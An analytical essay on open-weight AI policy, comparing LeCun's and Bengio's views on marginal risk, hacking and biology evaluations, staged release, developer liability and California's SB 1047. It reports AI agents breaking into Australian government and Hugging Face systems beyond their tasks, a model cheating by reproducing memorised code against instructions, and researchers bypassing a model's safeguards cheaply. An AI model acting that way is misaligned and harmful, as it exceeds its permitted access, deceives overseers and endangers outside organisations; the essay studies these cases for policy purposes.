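LeCun's remark to TIME that people can get the same information from Google is a claim about marginal risk, with a search engine as the baseline. The US government reasoned similarly in July 2024, when the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The NTIA weighed the risks and benefits of open weights against those of closed models and older technology. It concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor showed that they would never be appropriate, and recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act on it.

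Marginal risk works well for judging a single release but less well for a long series of them. Suppose ten developers, one after another, publish a model 10% more capable than the best open model before it. Each can truthfully say that its release adds little, but together they make open models 2.6 times as capable. A regulator could avoid this problem by measuring every release against the models available on a fixed date.

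### A trial with novices in biology

The best test of LeCun's comparison with Google is a biology experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups working in a real laboratory. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use mid-2025 language models. Together, their tasks represented the laboratory work involved in building a virus.

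Of the novices with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. That is about four people in the first group and five in the second, and the difference was not statistically significant. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have reduced people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

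The trial is good evidence that models of that generation did not turn novices into competent virologists. But so few people finished that it could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. It also did not test trained biologists, who may gain more from advice.

Open models trail closed ones by months, so in 2026 people could probably download models about as capable as those in the trial. The result therefore suggests that releasing models of that level added little to what novices could do in biology. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Publishers also can't count on refusals to offset any added risk, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

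### GLM-5.3 and hacking

The evidence on hacking is newer and more worrying. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software without human help. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders. In August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with similar abilities that anyone can download.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws. The company considered the model so capable that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for more safety work, while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments.

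CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September and described it as the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic's team then published its own results on September 29 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), concluding that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do.

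Their main test counted complete exploits, which are working attacks on a software flaw. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The security firm Irregular instead tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry an attack through several stages in a simulated network. Z.ai published its own figures, which the journalists Baptista and Chen compared with those for Mythos 5, a later and stronger Anthropic model.

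| Tester and task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: complete exploits for known flaws in part of the Chrome browser | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic: full takeover of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| Irregular: multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different set |
| Z.ai: attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |

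GLM-5.3 had therefore roughly caught up with the model that Anthropic withheld in April, but not with the best closed models of the autumn.

GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that all failed against Claude models with safeguards. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, and Vonk estimates that removing its safeguards would cost about $1,200.

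Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells access to closed models, which compete with capable models that customers can run themselves. LeCun had raised this kind of suspicion in November 2025, when he dismissed Anthropic's report on the Chinese hackers as one of several "dubious studies" meant to get open models regulated out of existence. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models. Nvidia has a commercial interest too, because it sells the chips that people need to run them.

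Other evidence supports Anthropic in this case. CAISI and Irregular both found that GLM-5.3 was better at hacking than any other open model they had tested. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, but Z.ai itself delayed the release because of what the model could do.

The scores may still overstate the model's ability to find new flaws. In one of Irregular's tests, it had to find faults that researchers had added to open-source software. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, explains that code memorized from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. But memory can't explain all of the model's results. Vonk recounts that one of Anthropic's researchers had it work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention, and it found several previously unknown flaws.

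In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did. A company that kept such a model on its own servers could retrain it and replace it for everyone. Z.ai can correct its next version, but the flaw will remain in the copies people have already downloaded.

The comparison between 50 exploits and 56 shows how capable GLM-5.3 is, but it doesn't measure marginal risk, because criminals could not use Mythos Preview. In August they could use hosted models with safeguards and older open models such as GLM-5.2, which scored zero on Anthropic's takeover test. GLM-5.3 was a large step up from those models.

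### Has the release done serious harm?

On October 6 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert responded to Anthropic's warning by arguing that little had visibly changed. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, according to the summary of his case in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He expected that such a leak would have led to more break-ins, accelerating existing trouble rather than causing a new kind of disaster.

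Over the rest of the month, companies disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people began to call it "Black October", and reports of hacking increased. Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but admits that he is nervous about it. He adds that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and accepts that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive upheaval across the software industry.

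The lack of attacks attributed to open models is weaker evidence than it seems. When someone misuses a hosted model, the company has records, which is how Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign. When someone runs GLM-5.3 on a private computer, the victim sees only the break-in and may never learn which model the attacker used. So attacks with open models could be common without anyone attributing them.

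Lambert has a stronger case against the most extreme warnings. In April Robert Wiblin, who has interviewed Bengio, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos Preview. If a model of that level had allowed criminals to shut down hospitals and power grids at will, people would have noticed, whether or not they could identify the model. By the end of October the damage had fallen mainly on companies that run large digital services. This is evidence against an immediate catastrophe, but two months is too short to rule out slower harm.

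### Do defenders or attackers gain more?

LeCun expects good AI to outmatch bad AI, because defenders outnumber attackers and have more money. He also thinks openness helps defenders, and often compares open AI with the open-source software that runs much of the internet, which thousands of people inspect and repair. With open weights, a bank's security team can use the model to search its private code for flaws without sending that code to another company, and can adapt the model to its own systems.

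The group that received Mythos Preview has already used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, which shows how much AI can help defenders. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. Lambert thinks open models help balance attack and defence, and he interprets reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system is working.

Bengio replies that attackers may have the advantage even when defenders have equally good AI. His argument is strongest for biology, where a vaccine takes months to test. Software looks easier to defend, but a repair has to reach every computer that needs it. Even if 95% of 10,000 clinics using the same program installed a repair within a week, an attacker could still target the other 500.

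An experiment by the research group Epoch AI shows that this delay matters. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, using about $1,000 of computing, produced working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser before Mozilla's published fixes had reached users. Mozilla could deliver its fixes faster, but a clinic with old equipment and no security staff has fewer options.

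The answer therefore depends on who has to make repairs. LeCun's argument is strongest for a cloud service, where one company can fix a flaw for all its customers in an afternoon, while Bengio's is strongest for a pathogen or for old medical equipment with thousands of separate owners.

Timing also matters, because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before criminals have an equally good model. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. In 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap for GLM-5.3 at six to seven months, a little more than CAISI's estimate of four.

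Part of defenders' current lead comes from companies keeping their best models closed. Defenders would lose that part if every frontier developer published its weights at once, as LeCun would like.

### Can developers make release safer?

One approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtering took less than 1% of the total computing power, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models the missing material with up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

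Filtering the training data is more durable than training a model to refuse, because removing a refusal restores access to knowledge the model already has, and a filtered model never learned it. But O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering is also less promising for preventing hacking, because much of a hacker's skill is ordinary programming skill, and removing that would make the model far less useful to customers.

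Developers can also estimate how dangerous a model would be if people misused it. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned a copy to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that the altered model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. The altered model was only slightly better at biology than other open models.

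A worst-case test is much more informative than a test of whether the finished product refuses requests, because it measures what the model can do once its safeguards are removed. But it measures only what the developer's staff could achieve at the time, and a criminal may have a better training method or new tools two years later. A company hosting the model could repeat the test each year and withdraw the model if the result changed.

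Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, used both kinds of test on its Inkling models. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, a fine-tuning study of the worst case, and trials by four outside organisations. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It acknowledged that matching existing models is not enough by itself, because a model that is easier to use or adapt may spread the same dangerous ability to more people.

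For stronger models, the company proposes expanding access in stages. It might first give vetted defenders access to a hosted version, then open a monitored service to the public, and later let customers fine-tune the model on the company's machines. It would publish the weights only if evidence from the earlier stages supported this. Defenders would have time to prepare, and the company would see how people used the model while it could still withdraw access.

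Z.ai's two-week delay was a very short version of this. It may have been long enough to test the model, but hardly long enough for the owners of critical software to find and fix thousands of flaws and distribute the fixes. Thinking Machines Lab also warns that slow stages would leave defenders learning from a model weaker than those attackers already have. It doesn't propose a fixed length for each stage, and a developer that earns nothing from waiting has a reason to keep the stages short.

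### When is it worth waiting?

A calculation shows what LeCun and Bengio would need to disagree about. Suppose a developer has a model that would be useful for 24 months, and each month of open use brings a benefit of 1. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case release would cause a harm of $H$, measured in the same units. The developer can release the weights now, or wait six months and find out for certain whether the model is dangerous.

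Publishing now is worth, on average,

$$24 - 0.05H$$

If the developer waits, there is a 95% chance that the model proves safe and brings 18 months of benefit. Otherwise the developer keeps it closed, and there is neither benefit nor harm. Waiting is therefore worth

$$0.95 \times 18 = 17.1$$

Waiting is better when $0.05H$ exceeds 6.9, so $H$ must exceed 138. The harm would have to outweigh eleven and a half years of the model's benefits. A spell of extra fraud might not cause that much harm, but a successful attack on a country's hospitals could.

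For a general probability of danger $p$, the threshold is

$$H > 18 + \frac{6}{p}$$

If the chance of danger is 1%, the harm has to exceed 618 months of benefits to justify waiting. At 0.1%, it has to exceed 6,018 months, or about 500 years. LeCun can therefore care about harm and still favour immediate release, if he thinks that danger is very unlikely. Bengio can favour waiting even at 1%, because the harms he has in mind are far larger than any benefit from having a model six months earlier.

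The result also depends on how much the developer learns from testing. If six months of testing would detect a dangerous model only half the time, and the chance that the model is dangerous is 5%, the harm above which waiting is better rises from 138 to 258. If testing reveals nothing and defenders don't use the time, waiting only loses six months of benefits. Staged release lowers the threshold. If the developer safely hosts the model during the wait and users get 0.8 of the monthly benefit, waiting is worth 21.9 instead of 17.1, and it is the better choice for any harm above 42.

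A rival can upset all of this. Suppose there is a probability $q$ that another developer will publish an equivalent model now whatever the first one does, and that the rival's model would cause the same harm. Waiting then prevents the harm only if the rival holds back, and it is better only when

$$H > \frac{138}{1-q}$$

| Chance that the rival publishes | Waiting is better when the harm exceeds |
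|---|---|
| 0% | 138 |
| 50% | 276 |
| 90% | 1,380 |
| 100% | Never |

Developers can use this as an excuse to publish anything, by arguing that somebody else will. But the table is based on the assumption that the rival's model would cause the same harm and provide none of the benefit. If the two models are equivalent, people can also get the benefit from the rival's model, so the first developer's release adds neither benefit nor harm. The decision then matters only if the rival does not publish, and the threshold in that case is still 138. A rival's release is a reason to publish only if the first developer's model offers a benefit that the rival's lacks, such as better performance in a language the rival neglected.

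The rival may also publish later. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai published a comparable model in August. Defenders used the months in between to find those 10,000 vulnerabilities, so the delay was useful. The law and security publication Lawfare ran an argument that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", so governments should concentrate on strengthening computer systems instead. Even if this is right, delaying a model's release gives governments more time to strengthen those systems.

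One developer can do little to make its rivals wait. A law could require every developer in a country to wait, but an American law would not have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3 in Beijing.

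## Should the law govern uses of AI or the making of models?

A law that made developers delay a release would regulate how companies make models. LeCun wants legislators to regulate products instead, and in October 2023 he called regulating AI research and development "incredibly counterproductive", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the Google Brain research group, also thinks the law should govern uses of AI rather than the making of models. In *Keep Open Source Free!*, Ng (2023) credits LeCun and himself with distinguishing technology from its applications. He would not regulate general-purpose models, which he considers technology, but he thinks applications need good rules, such as a medical device that uses a model with patients. He praised the EU's planned AI law for how it handled software that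 sorts job applications, but objected to the reporting duties it placed on companies that build the underlying models.

LeCun has not always distinguished so strictly between regulating uses of AI and regulating the making of models. A month before he made the "counterproductive" remark, LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, told a US Senate committee that Meta welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and on standards for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. A red-teaming standard is a rule for developers. He also said that not every model can or should be open. He was speaking as Meta's chief AI scientist, so this may have been the company's position more than his own.

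### The model as a tool

This position rests on the view that a model is a general tool and that harm depends on how someone uses it, so the user is responsible. Ng (2024), in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, he argues, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful.

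In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor supplied much of the theory for regulating uses of AI. Their example is a phishing email with a link. The email may look like any other message about a deadline, because the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A developer could stop the model from writing such emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

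Engineers in other fields also judge safety in context. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that safety engineers traditionally assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, while researchers working on frontier AI usually examine the model apart from any application.

The tool view justifies leaving development unregulated only if investigators can trace a harm to a particular use, the person or company that deployed the model could have prevented that harm, and the model has no harmful tendencies of its own.

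### A biased hiring tool

Suppose a retailer uses a tool built on a language model to decide whom to interview. The tool picks 150 of 400 men and 100 of 400 equally qualified women, so it selects women at two thirds the rate of men. In 1978, American regulators adopted a rule of thumb that a ratio below four fifths is a warning sign.

The tool view works well here. Rejected applicants know which employer turned them down, though the law may have to require the employer to disclose that it used AI. The employer can compare the two rates before relying on the tool, and can stop using it.

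The model may well have a harmful tendency of its own, since the retailer never asked it to favor men and it could have learned to do so from its training data. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their argument is weaker for bias than for deliberate misuse. But the tendency does this harm only when someone uses the model to choose between people, so a law that binds employers can still prevent that harm.

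### A cyberattack by an untraceable person

Suppose a criminal downloads a model like GLM-5.3, removes its safeguards, and uses it on a private computer to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom. The model did what the criminal wanted, so the harm did not come from any tendency of its own. But the criminal is also the deployer, and has no wish to prevent the harm.

The technology trade group NetChoice (2024) published a joint letter from eight organisations opposed to SB 1047, a Californian bill on frontier models. They said that legislation holding "bad actors directly responsible" could deal with any misuse. But hacking is already a crime in most countries, and another law against it would do little if the police cannot find the hacker.

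The motor comparison has also weakened. Someone who buys a motor still needs explosives and a guidance system to make a guided bomb. But GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the British institute's hardened network without human help, so a criminal with an equally capable model and no safeguards would have much less left to build.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attacks arrive, using tools such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites, which can work even when nobody knows who the attacker is. The two would also require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, but in this case the only host is the criminal. The developer may then be the only identifiable party that could have reduced the risk, by testing the model before publishing it. But a court in the hospital's country may have no power over a developer in Beijing.

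### An agent that does harm before any product exists

The third case has already happened. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June 2026, "during internal training and evaluation". Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that one agent reached public and non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

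Rules for products would not have covered this, because the agent was not serving a customer. Such harm may not come only from what a user wants, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had recognised that the attack was outside their task.

A supporter of the tool view could reply that testing is itself a use, and that OpenAI was the user. *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took roughly this position, calling the breach the responsibility of OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents". The reply is sensible, but it gives up the distinction between use and development that LeCun and Ng want to protect, because if the law may govern testing as a use, it may govern research and development.

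LeCun's criticism of AI companies makes his own position harder to defend. He once complained that such regulation implies incompetence. But in 2026 he told Forlini that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and that the sandboxes in the recent incidents were "horribly designed". If he is right, a rule requiring secure sandboxes would address that fault. Governments already regulate laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, whether or not they sell anything.

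The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules. Treasury Secretary Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). But *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt whether existing American law covers agents that act without instructions.

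Victims also have to know what happened before they can sue. OpenAI found the Australian breaches in August and reported them in September, through a general email address (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). Australia could not have sued in July because it did not yet know about the breaches. A duty to look for such incidents and report them quickly would apply to the developer whether or not it had a product on sale.

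### The case for duties on developers

Developers know what data they used, which behaviour they rewarded and what went wrong in testing. They can also often reduce a risk more cheaply than their customers can. Lawyers call the party in this position the least-cost avoider, and many argue that it should bear the duty.

Suppose 500 employers use hiring tools built on the same model. If each spends $20,000 finding and correcting bias, the total is $10 million. If the developer instead spends $1 million correcting the model, and each employer then spends $5,000 checking the tool with its own applicants, the total is $3.5 million. So sharing the duty may be cheaper than leaving it all to the user, even in the case that best suits the tool view.

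Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that developers have a reason not to look hard for ways to misuse their own models. A developer that found a misuse it could not prevent would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a dangerous model. The two therefore want outsiders to lead this testing. Bengio reached a similar conclusion in Fortune (2024), where he wrote that society cannot let companies "grade their own homework".

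In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, Marcus replies to critics such as Ng that people take liability for granted with cars, aircraft and medicine. The manufacturer of a badly made motor can also be liable if the motor sets fire to a kitchen, even though another company put it in a blender. An AI agent that attacks computers nobody asked it to attack seems closer to a defective motor than to a working motor that somebody has put in a bomb.

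Opponents reply that developers cannot foresee every use. Marcus's *Dear Fei-Fei* quotes the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li making this objection, particularly on behalf of "budding coders and entrepreneurs." It is a good argument against making developers guarantee that nobody will ever do harm with their models, but a weaker one against requiring them to test for a few severe dangers, because a developer can find out whether a model can break into a hardened network without predicting who might try it or why. Legislators can also exempt beginners. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that the bill Li opposed imposed compliance duties only on developers that trained models with very large and costly amounts of computing power.

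The other reply is that liability for what users do would deter open release. Suppose publishing a model would bring the public $100 million in benefits, of which the developer would receive $5 million through consulting work and a better reputation. Suppose also that a user has a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $10 million. Society would expect to gain $90 million from publication, but a developer that had to pay for all the damage would expect to lose $5 million and would keep the model closed.

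The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that if frontier AI does more good than harm, companies should be able to build it profitably even under strict (no-fault) liability. That is plausible for a company that charges its users, but much less so for one that gives its model away, because most of the benefit goes to other people, so Ng is right about this cost.

Liability for carelessness would deter open release much less. A developer that had tested its model properly and found no serious danger would not have to pay for a crime someone else committed with it. The organisations behind the joint letter opposed even a duty of reasonable care, arguing that developers cannot completely control their users. But developers can test a model carefully without that control.

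### Preparing society instead

Someone can doubt the value of controlling models without sharing LeCun's belief that current AI is weak. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want to make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm. They call resilience the most neglected defence and say it "must become central".

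They also argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does, and that this will determine how quickly AI has effects. If AI designs medicines faster, for example, clinical trials will still take years unless governments change how trials work. This view differs from that of people who expect superintelligence to overcome such obstacles, and from that of people who want to keep existing institutions as they are.

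Resilience helps most against the untraceable hacker. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records and has practised working without its computers can go on treating patients, whoever attacked it and whichever model they used. Resilience would have helped against a stray agent too, since a better-protected Medicare portal might have kept the agent out. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes assessing a country's vulnerability and resilience alongside its AI models, because testing a model before release is a poor way to predict what will happen afterwards.

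Resilience also takes time, and its cost falls largely on people who did not create the risk. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in 2024 that defences outside the model "impose a great cost on the rest of society", and said that developers had a moral responsibility to bear some of the cost of misuse, although no law required them to. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI promised money for Australia's cyber defences after the Medicare breach. A law could make such payments compulsory.

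Resilience seems less likely to protect people from an AI system that nobody could stop, which is Bengio's main fear. But Kapoor and colleagues favour "a broad portfolio of defenses" rather than resilience alone. The portfolio includes alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Their position is therefore compatible with some duties on developers, and is not simply a newer version of LeCun's.

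### If AI systems act on their own

Narayanan and Kapoor applied their 2024 argument mainly to misuse, and said it was weaker for accidents and for models that cheat to earn a reward. That limit matters much more now that agents have attacked outside organisations during tests.

Their point about context still holds. An agent with no way to send messages outside its sandbox can do far less harm than the same agent with internet access and passwords, so the law should still address how people deploy it. Rules for hiring tools and medical devices are also still useful. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, reasonably argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it.

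People also remain responsible for what agents do. Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* that language models continue a "plot" that people have begun, and cannot step back and take responsibility for it as their own. This supports Bessent's view that nobody should blame the agents, but it doesn't settle which people are responsible. The tool view usually holds the user responsible, which is often wrong for an agent.

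Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find cheaper delivery, and the agent breaks into a courier company's booking system to change the prices. The developer should bear most of the responsibility, because the owner gave an ordinary instruction and had no way to examine the agent's training, while the developer could have tested whether the agent breaks into systems to save money. The owner would bear much more of the responsibility if they had switched off a check that required human approval before the agent entered another company's system.

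## Why did they take opposite sides on SB 1047?

In 2024 Bengio campaigned for California's Senate Bill 1047, and LeCun campaigned against it. The bill, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced that February, would have put legal duties on the developers of the largest AI models. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

### What the final bill required

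A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law treats a model as potentially dangerous. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set one at 10^26 arithmetic operations, and covered a model only if that computation also cost more than $100 million. In June 2024, a RAND researcher told TIME that no existing system qualified. Meta's largest open model that summer, Llama 3.1 405B, had used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold. From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations, but could adjust the $100 million only for inflation.

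The duties concerned "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision, if the act would be a serious crime for a person. The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, so the definition already accounted for LeCun's usual defence of open models, that people can find the same things on Google.

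Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish a safety plan explaining how the developer would test the model and when it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

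The attorney general could have sued for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeated violation. If that computing cost $200 million, the limits would have been $20 million and $60 million.

### How the August amendments changed it

Wiener narrowed the bill considerably on August 15. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, explains the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Developers would now pay penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They no longer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The requirement to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe became a requirement to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*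 likewise found that the amendments shifted liability from before a harm occurred to after it. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a dangerous release.

Brookings points out that developers already owe reasonable care under existing law. In its view, the bill mostly clarified what that care means for a frontier model, so a veto would not remove the liability for carelessness that some critics objected to.

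The amendments also settled who would be responsible for a modified open model. A start-up that spent $2 million on fine-tuning a covered model would have had no duties, because the bill exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million and no agency could lower that figure. A company that spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have become the developer of a new covered model. The original developer would have been responsible for harm from a modified copy only if its own model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm. It would not have been responsible if a criminal could have built an equally dangerous model just as easily without the original model.

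### Bengio's case for the bill

On August 7, eight days before the amendments, Bengio wrote to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature with Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". The bill required no licences, let companies assess their own risks, and did not make them strictly liable for a catastrophe. They said it was less restrictive than the rules in Europe and China, and that large developers had already promised much of what it required.

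Some investors had dismissed the risks as science fiction. Bengio and colleagues answered that, if so, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them. This is a good argument about liability, since a company that is sure no catastrophe will happen should expect to pay nothing for one. It is weaker when applied to tests, audits and legal advice, which cost money even if nothing goes wrong.

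They also predicted that removing the bill's basic measures would look like a historic mistake "within a year", when more capable systems arrived. That was too early, because the clearest evidence for their view, the breach of Hugging Face, came almost two years after the letter.

In an August 15 Fortune article that Wiener's office helped to arrange, Bengio described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source but said he did not think it was good in all circumstances. He gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms forbade this, but the model was already public and, Bengio wrote, "we can never go back". He wrote that developers of much more advanced open models would need more than a clause against illegal activity in their terms of service to comply with the bill.

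The example shows why nobody can undo a release, but the bill would not have prevented this case. An image generator of that kind almost certainly cost far less than $100 million to train, and the harm, though terrible, did not meet the bill's definition of a critical harm. Bengio was using a present case to argue about future models. He also thought a democratic process should decide how much risk is acceptable, rather than "whichever AI company is most reckless or overconfident".

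### LeCun's case against it

LeCun objected that the bill would ruin open-source AI and that its supporters misunderstood how fast the technology was moving. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), an article sympathetic to the bill, quotes his posts. In June LeCun asked whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". He also wrote that without open-source AI there would be no academic research on large models and no start-ups: "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die."

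In September, about 120 current and former employees of AI companies supported the bill, and Hinton endorsed their statement. LeCun replied that many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, according to VentureBeat. He blamed inexperience, naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". He also signed an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill, identifying himself as a professor at New York University and not mentioning Meta.

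The employees had warned that powerful models might soon give more people access to biological weapons and help them attack critical infrastructure. The hacking results of 2026 largely support their warning about infrastructure, but the evidence on biology is much less clear. LeCun's view of the companies' lead has stronger support, since GLM-5.3 was only months behind the best American models at hacking.

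### Would the bill have ruined open-source AI?

The final text of SB 1047 would not have required a company that published its weights to shut down anyone else's copy. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the training and any copies "controlled by a developer". The text therefore does not support the several critics who said that the shutdown rule would destroy open-source AI because a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. One of them, Fei-Fei Li, wrote that this "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community.

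The rule on release was a more serious obstacle. A developer had to test for the risks of changes that people might make after release, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. Read literally, the definition of a "derivative" included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, but the developer still had to consider whether its original model would materially enable a harm. People can remove an open model's refusals cheaply, so a careful developer would have had to show that the model was safe enough without them, as OpenAI tried to do voluntarily before it published gpt-oss in 2025.

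The bill's effect on open release would therefore have depended on the model. A developer could have tested a weak model and published it. If criminals could use a model to do $500 million of damage to a power grid, the developer would probably have had to keep it closed, though it might still have been offered as a hosted service with safeguards. LeCun believes that present models are weak, in which case the ban would rarely have applied to them. His prediction of ruin makes more sense if his opponents were right about how capable the models would become.

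He could reply that uncertainty about the law would deter companies from publishing even a safe model. The developer in the earlier example would gain $5 million from publishing a model but would expect to pay $10 million in damages under strict liability. Under SB 1047, it would pay only if a court decided that it had not taken reasonable care. If it thinks there is a 20% chance of that ruling, its expected damages are $2 million, leaving aside the penalty, and it publishes. If it thinks the chance is 60%, its expected damages are $6 million and it doesn't publish. A vague standard could therefore deter a careful company that did not trust the courts to recognise its care.

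Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who also signed the letter asking for a veto, added that companies would copy each other's safety methods to protect themselves in court. The bill's text partly supports this, because courts would have had to compare a developer's safety plan with those of its rivals. But having a better plan than its rivals would also have counted in the developer's favour.

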